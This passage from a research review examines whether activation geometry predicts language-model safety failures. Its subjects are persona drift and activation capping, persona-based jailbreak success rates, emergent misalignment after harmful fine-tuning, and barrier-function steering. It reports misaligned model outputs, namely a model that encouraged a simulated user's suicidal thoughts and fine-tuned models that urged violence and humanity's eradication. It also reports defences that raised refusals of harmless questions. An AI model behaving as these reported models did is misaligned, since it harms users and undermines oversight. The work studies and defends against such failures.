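A high projection onto *v* means the model is close to its usual assistant persona. At the middle layer of each model, the axis had a cosine of more than 0.71 with the direction along which the roles varied most. Similarity to the assistant therefore seems to be a major way the models distinguish characters.

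To see how position changes during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user for up to 15 turns. The projection stayed in the assistant's range during coding and writing help. It fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. All three models tested showed this pattern with each of three simulated users.

This movement, which the researchers call persona drift, was only partly gradual. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore depended mainly on what the user had just written, although users' messages also reflect the conversation so far.

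The stability in coding conversations may not extend to much longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in a test of 23 frontier models on long coding sessions with AI agents. Some models drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed. The benchmark measures behaviour, especially self-presentation and tone, so its results don't show whether activations moved along the Assistant Axis or whether the models became more harmful. The tests also used transcripts from other systems, so it is still unknown whether all 23 models would drift in their own sessions.

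### Position and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether position predicts harm. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns, and measured the projection of each first reply. They then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, in separate conversations, and recorded the share that drew a harmful answer. This share tended to be higher when the first reply was further from the assistant, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

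This is a forecast, because the researchers measured the position before asking the harmful question. It also avoids the circularity in Park and colleagues' averages, since nobody fitted the axis to harmful outcomes. But a correlation of that size accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variance in harm rates, and the 2,750 openings come from 275 roles, so they are not independent.

Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, but further away, harmfulness depended on the role they played. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more harmful. The axis therefore measures distance from a mostly safe region, and a model can leave that region without approaching failure.

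A high projection would give a monitor better evidence of safety than a low one would give of danger. But a high projection might not be good evidence of safety under other kinds of attack. Karne's indirect requests don't ask the model to play a character, so a model could probably give harmful answers to them while staying close to its usual persona.

### Keeping the model near the assistant

Lu and colleagues also limited drift directly, with a method called activation capping. At selected layers, it replaces each activation *h* with

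*h*′ = *h* − *v* · min(*h·v* − *τ*, 0),

where *v* has length 1 and *τ* is the lowest projection allowed. If *τ* is 5 and an activation has a projection of 3, the minimum is −2, so the method adds 2*v* and the projection becomes 5. An activation with a projection of 7 stays as it is.

The researchers set *τ* at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing experiments. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, the cap reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%. Performance did not fall on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

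Many of the jailbreaks still worked with capping. Without it, they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three original models, so a 60% reduction would leave success rates of roughly 26% to 35%. The researchers chose the settings using these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the benefit could be smaller on new ones.

They then replayed several troubling conversations with the cap in place. In one of the originals, Llama drifted away from the assistant persona while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, it acknowledged the distress and suggested that the user connect with other people. These are individual examples with simulated users, but they cover failures that single-turn jailbreak tests miss.

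Capping the model's position changed how often it caused harm, which is causal evidence that Park and colleagues' study lacks. It doesn't show that risk rises steadily with distance. In another conversation, a jailbreak had Qwen play a broker of inside information, and Qwen's projection fell. Several ordinary requests for explanations then brought the projection back into the assistant's range. Qwen refused the next harmful question in half of the runs, so the same starting position could lead to a refusal in one run and not in another.

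### Scoring whole models

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, tried to rank whole models by safety without having them write any answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on recorded conversations of four kinds: ordinary ones (*B*), jailbreaks (*J*), the same jailbreaks with refusals in place of the original replies (*R*), and plain harmful requests (*P*). The last token's activation before each reply gives one point, so each conversation becomes a path through representation space.
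2. Fit a flat subspace to the ordinary activations. For each point on a path, find the part *r* of the activation that lies outside the subspace, and measure the angle between *r* and the path's next step. An angle below 90 degrees means that the path is moving further from ordinary activations.
3. Divide the paths into stages. At each stage, compare the angles from two kinds of conversation using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to the KL divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.
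4. Combine the divergences into one score.

If *D*ₛ(*J*,*B*) is the divergence between jailbreaks and ordinary conversations at stage *s*, the score is

½ [Σ *D*ₛ(*J*,*B*) / Σ *D*ₛ(*P*,*B*) + min *D*ₛ(*J*,*R*) / max *D*ₛ(*J*,*R*)].

The first ratio is high when jailbreaks stand out from ordinary conversations as clearly as plain harmful requests do. The second is high when the difference between the jailbreak and refusal paths stays steady. The score is therefore based on the assumption that a safer model represents these kinds of conversation more distinctly. It doesn't measure how close a particular prompt is to failure.

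Lin and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with 21 ordinary safety tests, with more than 7,000 cases in total. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of models appear in the same order in both rankings. They report strong agreement overall and nearly perfect agreement within selected groups of models.

The scores listed for individual models don't support the overall claim. For the 35 models with complete entries, the τ between the geometric score computed from the formula and the listed overall safety score is only about 0.1. This means the two scores put about 55% of pairs of models in the same order, when chance would give 50%. Llama-3-8B had the lowest geometric score of the 35 but the third-highest safety score. Scaling the two ratios to the same range makes almost no difference. Two models have identical entries for both ratios, so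 the list may contain a copying error, but one such error would not hide a strong relation. The method may still rank the models within some groups well.

The ranking also depends on the recorded conversations. When Lin and colleagues changed the jailbreak dataset in a test of ten models, the average τ between rankings was 0.54, which means about 23% of pairs changed order.

The method saves a great deal of computation because it needs no model to write attacks, no answers from the model under test and no judge. Lin and colleagues report that it uses less than 1% of the tokens and running time of ordinary testing. The token figure overstates the saving, because they count processing a whole example as one token, but a large saving is plausible.

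They also tested whether the geometry changes before behaviour does during training. When they trained a model to prefer safe answers, the divergence between jailbreaks and refusals shifted before the refusal rate in 74% of runs, by a median of 4.4 training steps. It shifted before the rate of unsafe answers in 45% of cases and after it in 48%, so it was not a consistent early sign of changes in that rate.

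### Similar geometry, different behaviour

Two models can also have similar geometry but behave differently. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) used short passages describing each of 21 emotion categories to compute a direction for each emotion in 12 small models. Jeong then calculated the cosine between every pair of directions within each model and compared the resulting patterns between models.

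Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B had very similar patterns, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But their behaviour differed on both of Jeong's measures of compliance. Under repeated pushback from a user, Qwen abandoned a correct answer in eight of ten scenarios and Llama in two. On instructions about format, such as answering in exactly three sentences, Llama scored 0.85 and Qwen 0.61.

This result has limited relevance to safety. Compliance here means yielding to pushback and following format rules, and Jeong states that it doesn't cover refusing harmful requests. There is also little reason to expect the arrangement of emotions to determine whether a model yields to pushback, and the result concerns only one pair of models and a few scenarios. It is a reason not to infer that two models are equally safe because their representations are similar in general, but it isn't evidence against a score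 based on harmful conversations, such as Lin and colleagues'.

Jeong's checks on method matter more for model-level scores. In one test, Jeong extracted emotion directions from Mistral 7B twice, changing only whether the software stored the model's numbers in 16 or 8 bits. The rank correlation between the two patterns was only 0.22, compared with 0.53 in Llama-3.1-8B. This test used stories that the models wrote themselves, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.81. Even so, a difference in geometry between two models could come from how someone ran them.

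### What the successful predictions have in common

The most accurate predictions came from Park and colleagues' probe, the only measure fully fitted to the outcome. Lu and colleagues built their axis without harm labels, using harmful outcomes only to choose the settings for capping, and its correlation with harmful answers was much weaker. Lin and colleagues gave their two ratios equal weight without fitting them to safety scores, and the agreement almost disappeared across their full list. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern suggests that activations contain information about failure that general-purpose measures miss.

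The test conditions were also narrow. Park and colleagues' probe results come from one attack method and 50 requests on two Llama-2 models, and Lu and colleagues' tests of harm mostly involved assigned personas. Lin and colleagues studied far more models and attacks, but their best agreement was within selected groups.

Most of the results concern averages. Lu and colleagues predicted a harm rate over 440 questions, which doesn't identify the questions a model will fail on, and Lin and colleagues gave each model a single score. The AUROC of Park and colleagues' probe is the exception because it measures predictions for single prompts, though repeated requests probably raised it. A developer could use averages to compare system prompts or decide which personas need more testing. But a monitor has to judge one request at a time, so it needs a prediction for each prompt, which distance to harmful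 fine-tuning data can provide.

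## Predicting the effects of harmful fine-tuning from distance to its data

Fine-tuning is a good test of whether distance predicts failure, because we can measure each prompt's position in representation space before the training and see which prompts get harmful answers after it. The most striking results come from a side effect of fine-tuning called emergent misalignment.

### Emergent misalignment

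Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a model picks up from narrow training. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for humanity to be eradicated.

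The flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

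How often it appears depends heavily on the test. In the original study, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to a set of 48. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training early usually avoided it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is also highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

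### Distance to the training data

Li and colleagues studied which prompts would draw malicious answers from models after harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six open models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, on insecure code or one of three sets of harmful advice. This gave 12 combinations of model and dataset.

To choose test prompts, they instructed a small model to be evil and had it answer 2,000 real requests to chatbots. They kept the 822 requests that drew clearly malicious answers, so every test prompt was one that a model could answer maliciously.

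Before fine-tuning, they ran each model on the training and test prompts and recorded the activation at each prompt's last token. They averaged the training prompts' activations to get a centre *μ*, then measured the cosine distance from each test prompt's activation to *μ*. After fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 scored each model's answers for malice from 0 to 100.

Prompts nearer the centre drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning (an average rank correlation of −0.73), but there was almost no such relationship before it (−0.07). The models' scores before fine-tuning also varied, sometimes by more than 20 points, so a shortage of malicious answers doesn't fully explain the near-zero correlation. On all 2,000 requests, the correlation averaged −0.75 for four models trained on insecure code.

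This distance is measured to the training data, not to a failure region. The training prompts in the medical set are ordinary questions, such as whether a new exercise routine affects eligibility to donate blood, and the harm is in the answers. A dataset with good answers to the same questions would have exactly the same centre. The distance can therefore show where the effects of harmful training are likely to be strongest, but not whether training will be harmful. A prompt near the centre also isn't close to failure in the model before fine-tuning.

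The pattern probably arises because fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on its training prompts, and similar activations shift in similar ways. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) reports evidence for this from two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The more a test prompt's activation overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more closely its shift during fine-tuning resembled theirs. In the middle layer, overlap explained 84% of the variation in this resemblance on average, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. These figures describe shifts in activations and don't measure misbehaviour.

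### From groups of prompts to single prompts

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of up to 20, and correlated the bins' average scores with distance. Averaging removes much of the variation that distance doesn't explain.

Li and colleagues report an average linear correlation of −0.72 over bins, which would correspond to only about −0.22 for single prompts. If distance explains 5% of the variance in single prompts' scores, the correlation for single prompts has a size of √0.05 ≈ 0.22. Averaging 20 prompts at similar distances keeps that 5% but divides the other 95% by 20, leaving 4.75%, so the correlation over bins has a size of √(5/9.75) ≈ 0.72. The −0.22 is a rough estimate because this calculation assumes that the relation is linear and that the unexplained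 variation is independent between prompts.

Li and colleagues also reported results from the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, which makes the reported correlation even stronger. But the correlation was negative across many layers, so the choice of layer did not create it.

Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for single prompts without binning. They projected each prompt's activation before fine-tuning onto 150 random directions and squared the projections. They then fitted a regression from these values to the prompts' scores after fine-tuning. In cross-validation, the regression explained 20% to 50% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.71. Activations before fine-tuning therefore contain a good deal of information about how individual prompts will score, and distance to the centre probably captures only a small part of it. However, fitting the regression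 required scores from the fine-tuned model.

### Open-ended prompts and the judge

Distance may also be a proxy for how much freedom a prompt gives the model. A request for advice, for example, leaves more room for malice than a request to translate a sentence. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the prompts for open-endedness and found that more open-ended prompts lay closer to the centres of all three advice datasets. Open-endedness could therefore explain much of the correlation in the eight combinations that used those datasets. Comparing prompts with similar open-endedness would test this directly.

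The insecure-code dataset showed no such pattern, so its four combinations are better evidence that distance predicts the effects of fine-tuning. Their correlations ranged from −0.64 to −0.86 on the 2,000 unfiltered requests.

The scores for malice are only moderately reliable. On 200 answers, the rank correlation between GPT-5.4's scores and human scores was 0.60, and its agreement with two other AI judges was about the same. Random errors by the judge can't explain the result, because they would weaken a correlation with distance, but a systematic error could explain it, for example if the judge gave higher malice scores to the kinds of answers that open-ended prompts invite.

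### When Euclidean distance reversed the result

For Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code, the sign of the correlation depended on how distance was measured. Prompts nearer the training data got answers that were more malicious with cosine distance but less malicious with Euclidean distance.

The squared Euclidean distance from an activation *h* to the centre *μ* is

‖*h* − *μ*‖² = (‖*h*‖ − ‖*μ*‖)² + 2‖*h*‖‖*μ*‖(1 − cos *θ*),

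where *θ* is the angle between them. The first term depends only on the two lengths. In this model, the cosines were all between 0.95 and 0.99, while the activations' lengths varied widely around an average of about 62,000. Euclidean distance therefore measured mostly length, and over the bins its rank correlation with length was 0.99.

For example, suppose the centre has a length of 50. An activation of length 70 with a cosine of 0.99 is 21.7 units from it, and one of length 55 with a cosine of 0.95 is 17.3 units from it. The first is nearer by angle but farther by Euclidean distance. In Gemma, longer activations also went with more malicious answers (correlation 0.75), so Euclidean distance rose with malice.

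The same base model trained on bad medical advice did not show the reversal. Longer activations again went with more malicious answers, but they lay closer to the centre of the medical data, with a correlation of −0.89 between length and Euclidean distance. This is probably because the centre was longer than most of the test prompts' activations. A Euclidean result in this model can therefore depend on whether the training prompts have long or short activations. Someone who tried only Euclidean distance on the insecure-code model would have concluded that prompts far from the training data were the most dangerous.

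### Rewording and random tokens

Plain distance predicts poorly when prompts differ in wording but hardly in meaning. Li and colleagues made 200 variants of the original study's eight questions by adding random tokens to the end, and 100 more by paraphrasing. Adding tokens alone changed the average malice of a question's answers by 51 to 74 points between the lowest and highest variants, depending on the model. Distance predicted little of this variation.

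They then fitted a direction *v* to the outcomes. Using the 822 prompts and their malice scores *yᵢ*, they chose the *v* that minimises

(1/*n*) Σ ((*hᵢ* − *μ*)·*v* − *yᵢ*)² + *α*‖*v*‖²,

where the last term discourages large weights. The activations *hᵢ* still came from the model before fine-tuning, but in this test they were averages over the tokens of an answer. The prediction for a new prompt is (*h* − *μ*)·*v*, so it depends on which way the prompt lies from the training data as well as how far. The table gives the average rank correlation with malice, computed over bins within each question. A good distance measure would have a strongly negative correlation and a good direction a strongly positive one.

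| Model and training data | Change to the prompt | Distance | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Added tokens | −0.06 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.12 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.33 |

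The fitted direction worked on variants that were not used to fit it, which is good evidence that the changes in behaviour follow some structure in the activations. But fitting it requires a fine-tuned model and scores for hundreds of its answers, whereas distance to the centre can be measured before any fine-tuning. A developer could use distance to decide which topics to test first, and then fit a direction to the results.

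### A shared misalignment direction

A rival explanation is that narrow training strengthens a general tendency to misbehave, which the model then shows on all kinds of prompts. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models by taking a difference in mean activations. Li and colleagues report that directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosines above 0.8 with one another. Adding such a direction could cause misalignment, and removing it could reduce misalignment.

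Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, computed a similar direction without fine-tuning. A persona vector is the model's average activation under a system prompt to show a trait, such as being evil, minus its average under a prompt to show the opposite. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes their finding that these vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning causes. Chen and colleagues also used projections onto the vectors to screen training data for harmful effects. Like the Assistant Axis, a persona vector measures position relative to a character, whereas Li and colleagues' distance measures it relative to a dataset.

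The strongest recent evidence for a shared structure comes from Nadaf, who ran the same answers through the original Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The main differences between the two sets of activations formed a small set of directions, called a persona subspace. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing this subspace from its activations. The rate of misaligned answers was 0%, compared with 27.7% without the removal and 27.5% when Nadaf removed a random subspace of the same size. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

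The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so it may have blocked learning of bad behaviour altogether and not just its spread to other topics. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that had already been fine-tuned, misalignment fell by only about a third.

Models trained on different kinds of advice also resemble one another. Nadaf compared how training on medical, financial and sports advice shifted the activations, and found a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for random changes to the weights. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found a similar overlap among attention heads in a 3-billion-parameter model. Of the five heads that contributed most to each model's misalignment direction, three were the same in all three models. Replacing the five heads' outputs with those of the original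 model cut misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5% after financial training, from 41.7% to 11.1% after sports training and from 38.9% to 22.9% after medical training. These rates come from only nine prompts, but replacing random sets of heads had much less effect.

### Where the directions diverge

All three of those datasets consist of advice. When Li and colleagues compared models trained on data in other formats, much of the similarity disappeared. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the average cosine was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from medical advice rewritten as code had a cosine of 0.46 with the original medical direction. Rewriting a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences as code lowered its direction's cosine with the original medical direction from 0.80 to −0.12.

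Training on code versions of the datasets caused about half as much misalignment as training on conversational versions with the same content. This fits the distance account, since the code versions are further from the test questions.

An intervention also suggests that bad medical advice and insecure code strengthen different misalignment directions. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%. If both datasets strengthened one common direction, removing either version should have lowered the rate. The result comes from one model, and without a comparison to random directions it is hard to tell how much of the increase was specific to the insecure-code direction.

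Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a related result in Qwen2.5-32B. Removing the model's own direction after medical training cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, while removing the insecure-code direction did not reduce it. They also question the high cosines among advice datasets. Activations vary much more along some axes than others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. After they rescaled the axes to even out this variation, the cosine between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest cosine among the six pairs was 0.27, between insecure code and medical advice. Directions from repeated training runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so random differences between runs don't explain the low values.

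Training method, as well as format, may explain why Li and colleagues' insecure-code directions differed. They updated all of each model's weights, whereas many other studies use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Drake and Eberstadt found that LoRA training on insecure code moved Qwen2.5-32B towards the misalignment direction and made 3.4% of its answers misaligned. Full fine-tuning on the same data moved the model away from that direction and left the rate at 0.3%. This might not hold for Olmo, but a fair test of format would also vary the training method.

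Models can also misbehave at similar rates while describing themselves very differently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, asked fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B whether they resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system. Models trained on medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one, although the legal and security models gave harmful answers about as often as the first group. This is evidence against a single evil persona. It also suggests that the format of the training data is not the whole explanation, since the legal and security models described themselves the same way as the code models.

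Li and colleagues' argument against the persona account is less convincing. They gave four models an evil system prompt instead of fine-tuning them, and found an average correlation of only −0.08 between malice and distance to the insecure-code data. But this average combines +0.69 for Gemma with −0.66 for Olmo, which is almost the same as Olmo's correlation after fine-tuning (−0.65). The two accounts are also compatible, because fine-tuning could strengthen a persona that then appears most readily on prompts resembling the training data.

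Even when a persona direction does affect behaviour, moving a model away from it does not always make the model safer. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while pushing its activations away from the direction. After training, 50% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 24% without the push and 16% to 19% with random pushes. They attribute this to the training compensating for the push by strengthening the persona.

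Drake and Eberstadt also tried to predict which datasets would cause the most misalignment. Direct distance in activation space predicted this only weakly. They did better by moving activations along the persona direction and measuring the change in the model's error on its training data. In fully fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, this method correctly ranked the four datasets by the misalignment they caused: 0.1% for insecure code, 6.4% for sports, 13.9% for financial and 21.7% for medical advice. Four datasets can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect ranking would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The method also requires the fine-tuned model, whose behaviour a developer could test directly.

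## Distance now and failure later in the answer

All the distances so far describe a position at one moment, but a model writes a harmful answer over many tokens. Control theory, which engineers use to keep vehicles and robots within safe limits, has separate measures for how far a system is from failure now and how close it will come to failure later.

### Margin and value

Control theorists start from a failure set, which contains every state in which the failure has already happened. A margin function *l*(*z*) measures how far a state *z* is from this set, and it is negative inside the set. A probe's margin can play this part if its sign is positive for safe activations. A safety value function *V*(*z*) is the smallest margin the system will have from *z* onwards if it takes the best available actions:

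*V*(*z*) = min(*l*(*z*), max *V*(*z′*)),

where *z′* is the next state and the maximum runs over the available actions. The maximum selects the action with the safest future, and the minimum keeps the worst moment along the way.

Two cars face a cliff and cannot turn. The margin is the distance to the edge. One car is parked a metre away, so its margin is 1, and because it can stay there, its value is also 1. The other is 50 metres away and moving at 30 metres per second. If it can brake at 6 m/s², it needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. Its margin is 50 but its value is 50 − 75 = −25, and even with full braking it will go over the edge at about 17 metres per second. Ranking the cars by distance wrongly rates the parked car as the more dangerous. Measuring distance more accurately would not fix this, because the danger also depends on the car's speed and the strength of its brakes.

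A safety filter uses the value function to decide when to intervene. It leaves the driver alone while the next state has a positive value, and takes over with the safest action when the value is about to reach zero.

### Learned margins in robots

Nobody can write down a formula for how far a robot is from spilling an open bag of sweets. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) instead learned the margin and value functions from camera images. They used a world model, a network that compresses each image into a vector called a latent and predicts the next latent from the current one and the robot's action. A latent is the robot's counterpart of a language model's activation. For the margin function, they trained a classifier on latents from images of failures and images of safe states. They then computed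 the value function using the world model's predictions.

In one simulated sequence, a robot arm reached for a block and knocked over its two neighbours. The classifier flagged only the last step, step 28, after the neighbours had fallen. The value function turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. When the value function was used as a safety filter, a block fell in 20% of runs, down from 36%.

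*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop et al., 2025) explains why a classifier's score is a poor measure of distance to failure. People can see in an image whether the sweets have spilled but can't easily judge how close they are to spilling, so the labels are only "safe" or "failed". A classifier can fit these labels by getting just the sign of its score right. The score therefore tends to be almost constant on each side of the boundary and to jump between them. A value function computed from these scores makes most actions look equally safe until shortly before failure.

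They also prove a bound. If the margin changes by at most *Lₗ* per unit of distance, the value changes by at most

*Lₗ* × max(1, (1 − *γ*)/(1 − *γL*_f)),

where *L*_f limits how fast nearby states can move apart, *γ* is a discount factor below 1, and *γL*_f must also be below 1. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a smooth value function requires a smooth margin. Because the bound is an upper limit, it proves only that a smooth margin is sufficient.

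Their experiments support the practical advice better. Penalising steep changes during training reduced the margin's largest jump between steps by 86%, with the same labels and similar accuracy. On a real robot, the unfiltered policy lifted the bag without spilling in 38% of 60 trials, and a filter with the smooth margin raised this to 80%. The same filter without smoothing also prevented every spill, but it stalled so often that the success rate stayed at 38%.

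Probes for harmful prompts usually learn from binary labels too. A linear probe's score can't level off the way a neural classifier's can, but its labels contain just as little information about how close a safe example was to failing.

### When the latent omits the danger

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied a planner that pushed a ball through a maze containing a block visible only to the camera. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. In an ordinary world model's latent space, the two scenes of a pair were typically about 80,000 times closer together than dangerous scenes from different pairs. The world model had learned to predict its own next latent, which it could do without using the block's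 position.

No distance, probe or value function computed from that latent can reliably distinguish the two scenes. A filter can still avoid most accidents by blocking more actions, and Mootz and colleagues measured the downside of doing so. They used conformal calibration, which sets the alarm threshold from the scores of held-out dangerous actions. With that threshold, a new dangerous action from the same source has at most a 2% chance of getting past the filter.

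At this setting, the filter on the ordinary latent refused 30% of safe actions. A filter on a separate encoder trained only on safety labels refused 16%. In runs where the goal was reachable, the planner reached it 39% of the time with the first filter and 72% with the second, the same as with no filter. The risk was also uneven under the 2% limit, because the filter on the ordinary latent accepted 15% of the actions that the block made dangerous. Adding safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped.

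A world model can also contain the relevant information and still predict the future wrongly. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The value function overestimated the car's safety, and the car hit an obstacle. One existing safeguard checks whether several predictions disagree, but here the predictions agreed and were wrong. Cao and Bansal instead used distance in latent space to judge how far to trust the model. They measured how far each predicted latent was from the one computed from the next image, and used recent errors to set a radius around each prediction. Their filter acted on the lowest value within that radius and steered the car away in time.

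### Barriers in a language model

A barrier function *b* is zero or positive in a safe set, and the barrier condition limits how quickly a system may approach the set's edge. For example, the condition might allow *b* to fall by at most a tenth of its current value at each step, so *b* could drop from 10 to 9 but not to 5.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, applied this idea to text with a method called BarrierSteer. They trained small neural networks *b₁*, …, *b_K* on a language model's activations at layer 20, and an activation *h* is in the safe set if every *b_k*(*h*) is at least zero. The set resembles the safety polytope but can have curved sides. To avoid handling each barrier separately, the method merges them into one,

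*B*(*h*) = −(1/*κ*) ln Σ exp(−*κb_k*(*h*)),

a smooth function that is never larger than the smallest *b_k*.

As the model writes, its activation moves from *hₜ₋₁* at one token to *hₜ* at the next. When *hₜ* violates the barrier condition, BarrierSteer replaces this step with the closest step *u* that satisfies

∇*B*(*hₜ*)·*u* + *αB*(*hₜ*) ≥ 0,

where ∇*B* is the direction in which *B* rises fastest and *α* sets the strength.

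Suppose that *B* changes by 1 for each unit moved, *α* is 0.01, and the activation goes from *B* = 1 at one token to *B* = −2 at the next. The model's own step is −3, but the condition requires a step of at least +0.02, so the method cancels the whole move towards the unsafe side and the steered activation ends at 1.02. If the activation had been at −2 for both tokens, the method would raise it only to −1.98.

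The table compares four models without and with BarrierSteer. The first two result columns show attack success rates, and the last shows the share of school mathematics problems each model solved.

| Model | Nine standard attacks | Adaptive attack | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 74% → 74% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 64% → 63% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 21% → 21% |
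| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 25% → 13% |

The adaptive attack is a harder test than the nine standard attacks, because it optimises its prompts against the defended model and supplied no training data. The standard attacks did supply training data, although the test used different harmful requests. Gemma's 53% is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 23 points over five training runs. On Qwen2-1.5B, the polytope method and steering with a fixed vector reduced mathematics performance by similar amounts.

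When Tran and colleagues ran the polytope method on Ministral-8B, standard attacks still succeeded 23.9% of the time, while Chen and colleagues had reported 3.3%. Results for this kind of defence therefore seem to depend a good deal on the setup.

On Qwen2-1.5B, raising *α* from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 13%, but raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 29% to 60%. With *α* lowered to 0.001, the standard attacks still succeeded only 0.2% of the time. A smaller *α* slows the return to the safe set but hardly affects how much of an unsafe move the method cancels, so the cancelling probably provides most of the protection against the standard attacks.

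Tran and colleagues also trained a separate barrier for each of 14 categories of harm. On average, a barrier for one category reduced the rate of harmful answers across all categories from 22.8% to 4.7%, and merging all 14 reduced it to 0.9%. A barrier for one category may work on others because the categories share much of their geometry, as Shah and colleagues' probes suggested, or because steering makes the model more cautious in general.

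### Dynamics, control and guarantees

The car's danger comes from its dynamics (the rules that determine its next state) and the limits of its brakes. BarrierSteer has no counterpart to either. Its equations assume that the controller can choose any step, so the controller could always hold a safe activation in place. *V*(*h*) then equals *l*(*h*) everywhere, and distance now is the same as distance later. The method is therefore more like a curved margin with a rule for correcting violations than a forecast.

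The training labels partly make up for this. Tran and colleagues labelled whole answers and gave every token of a harmful answer the label "unsafe", including those that came before any harmful content. A barrier can therefore learn to recognise openings that tend to lead to harm.

The dynamics of text are much less regular than a car's, because two possible next tokens can lead to activations that are far apart. Tran and colleagues treat the difference between neighbouring activations only as a local approximation and recheck the barrier at every token.

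Tran and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an activation inside the learned safe set stays there and one outside moves back towards it. The proof applies to whatever set the networks learned, so if the barrier classifies a harmful state as safe, the model may remain in that state without violating the guarantee. The researchers accept that the guarantee covers activations and not the generated text.

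Conformal calibration gives a guarantee that holds even if the boundary is learned badly, because the guarantee depends on held-out failures. But it requires future failures to resemble the held-out ones, and people who search for new jailbreaks are trying to find failures that don't.

We could also treat tokens as the available actions. A chatbot can almost always stop or refuse in the middle of an answer, so nearly every text that isn't yet harmful has a safe continuation. A value function that assumes the best actions would then rate almost everything as safe. Such a value function is more informative for an agent that acts in the world, where stopping may cause an accident.

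### Agents that drive and shop

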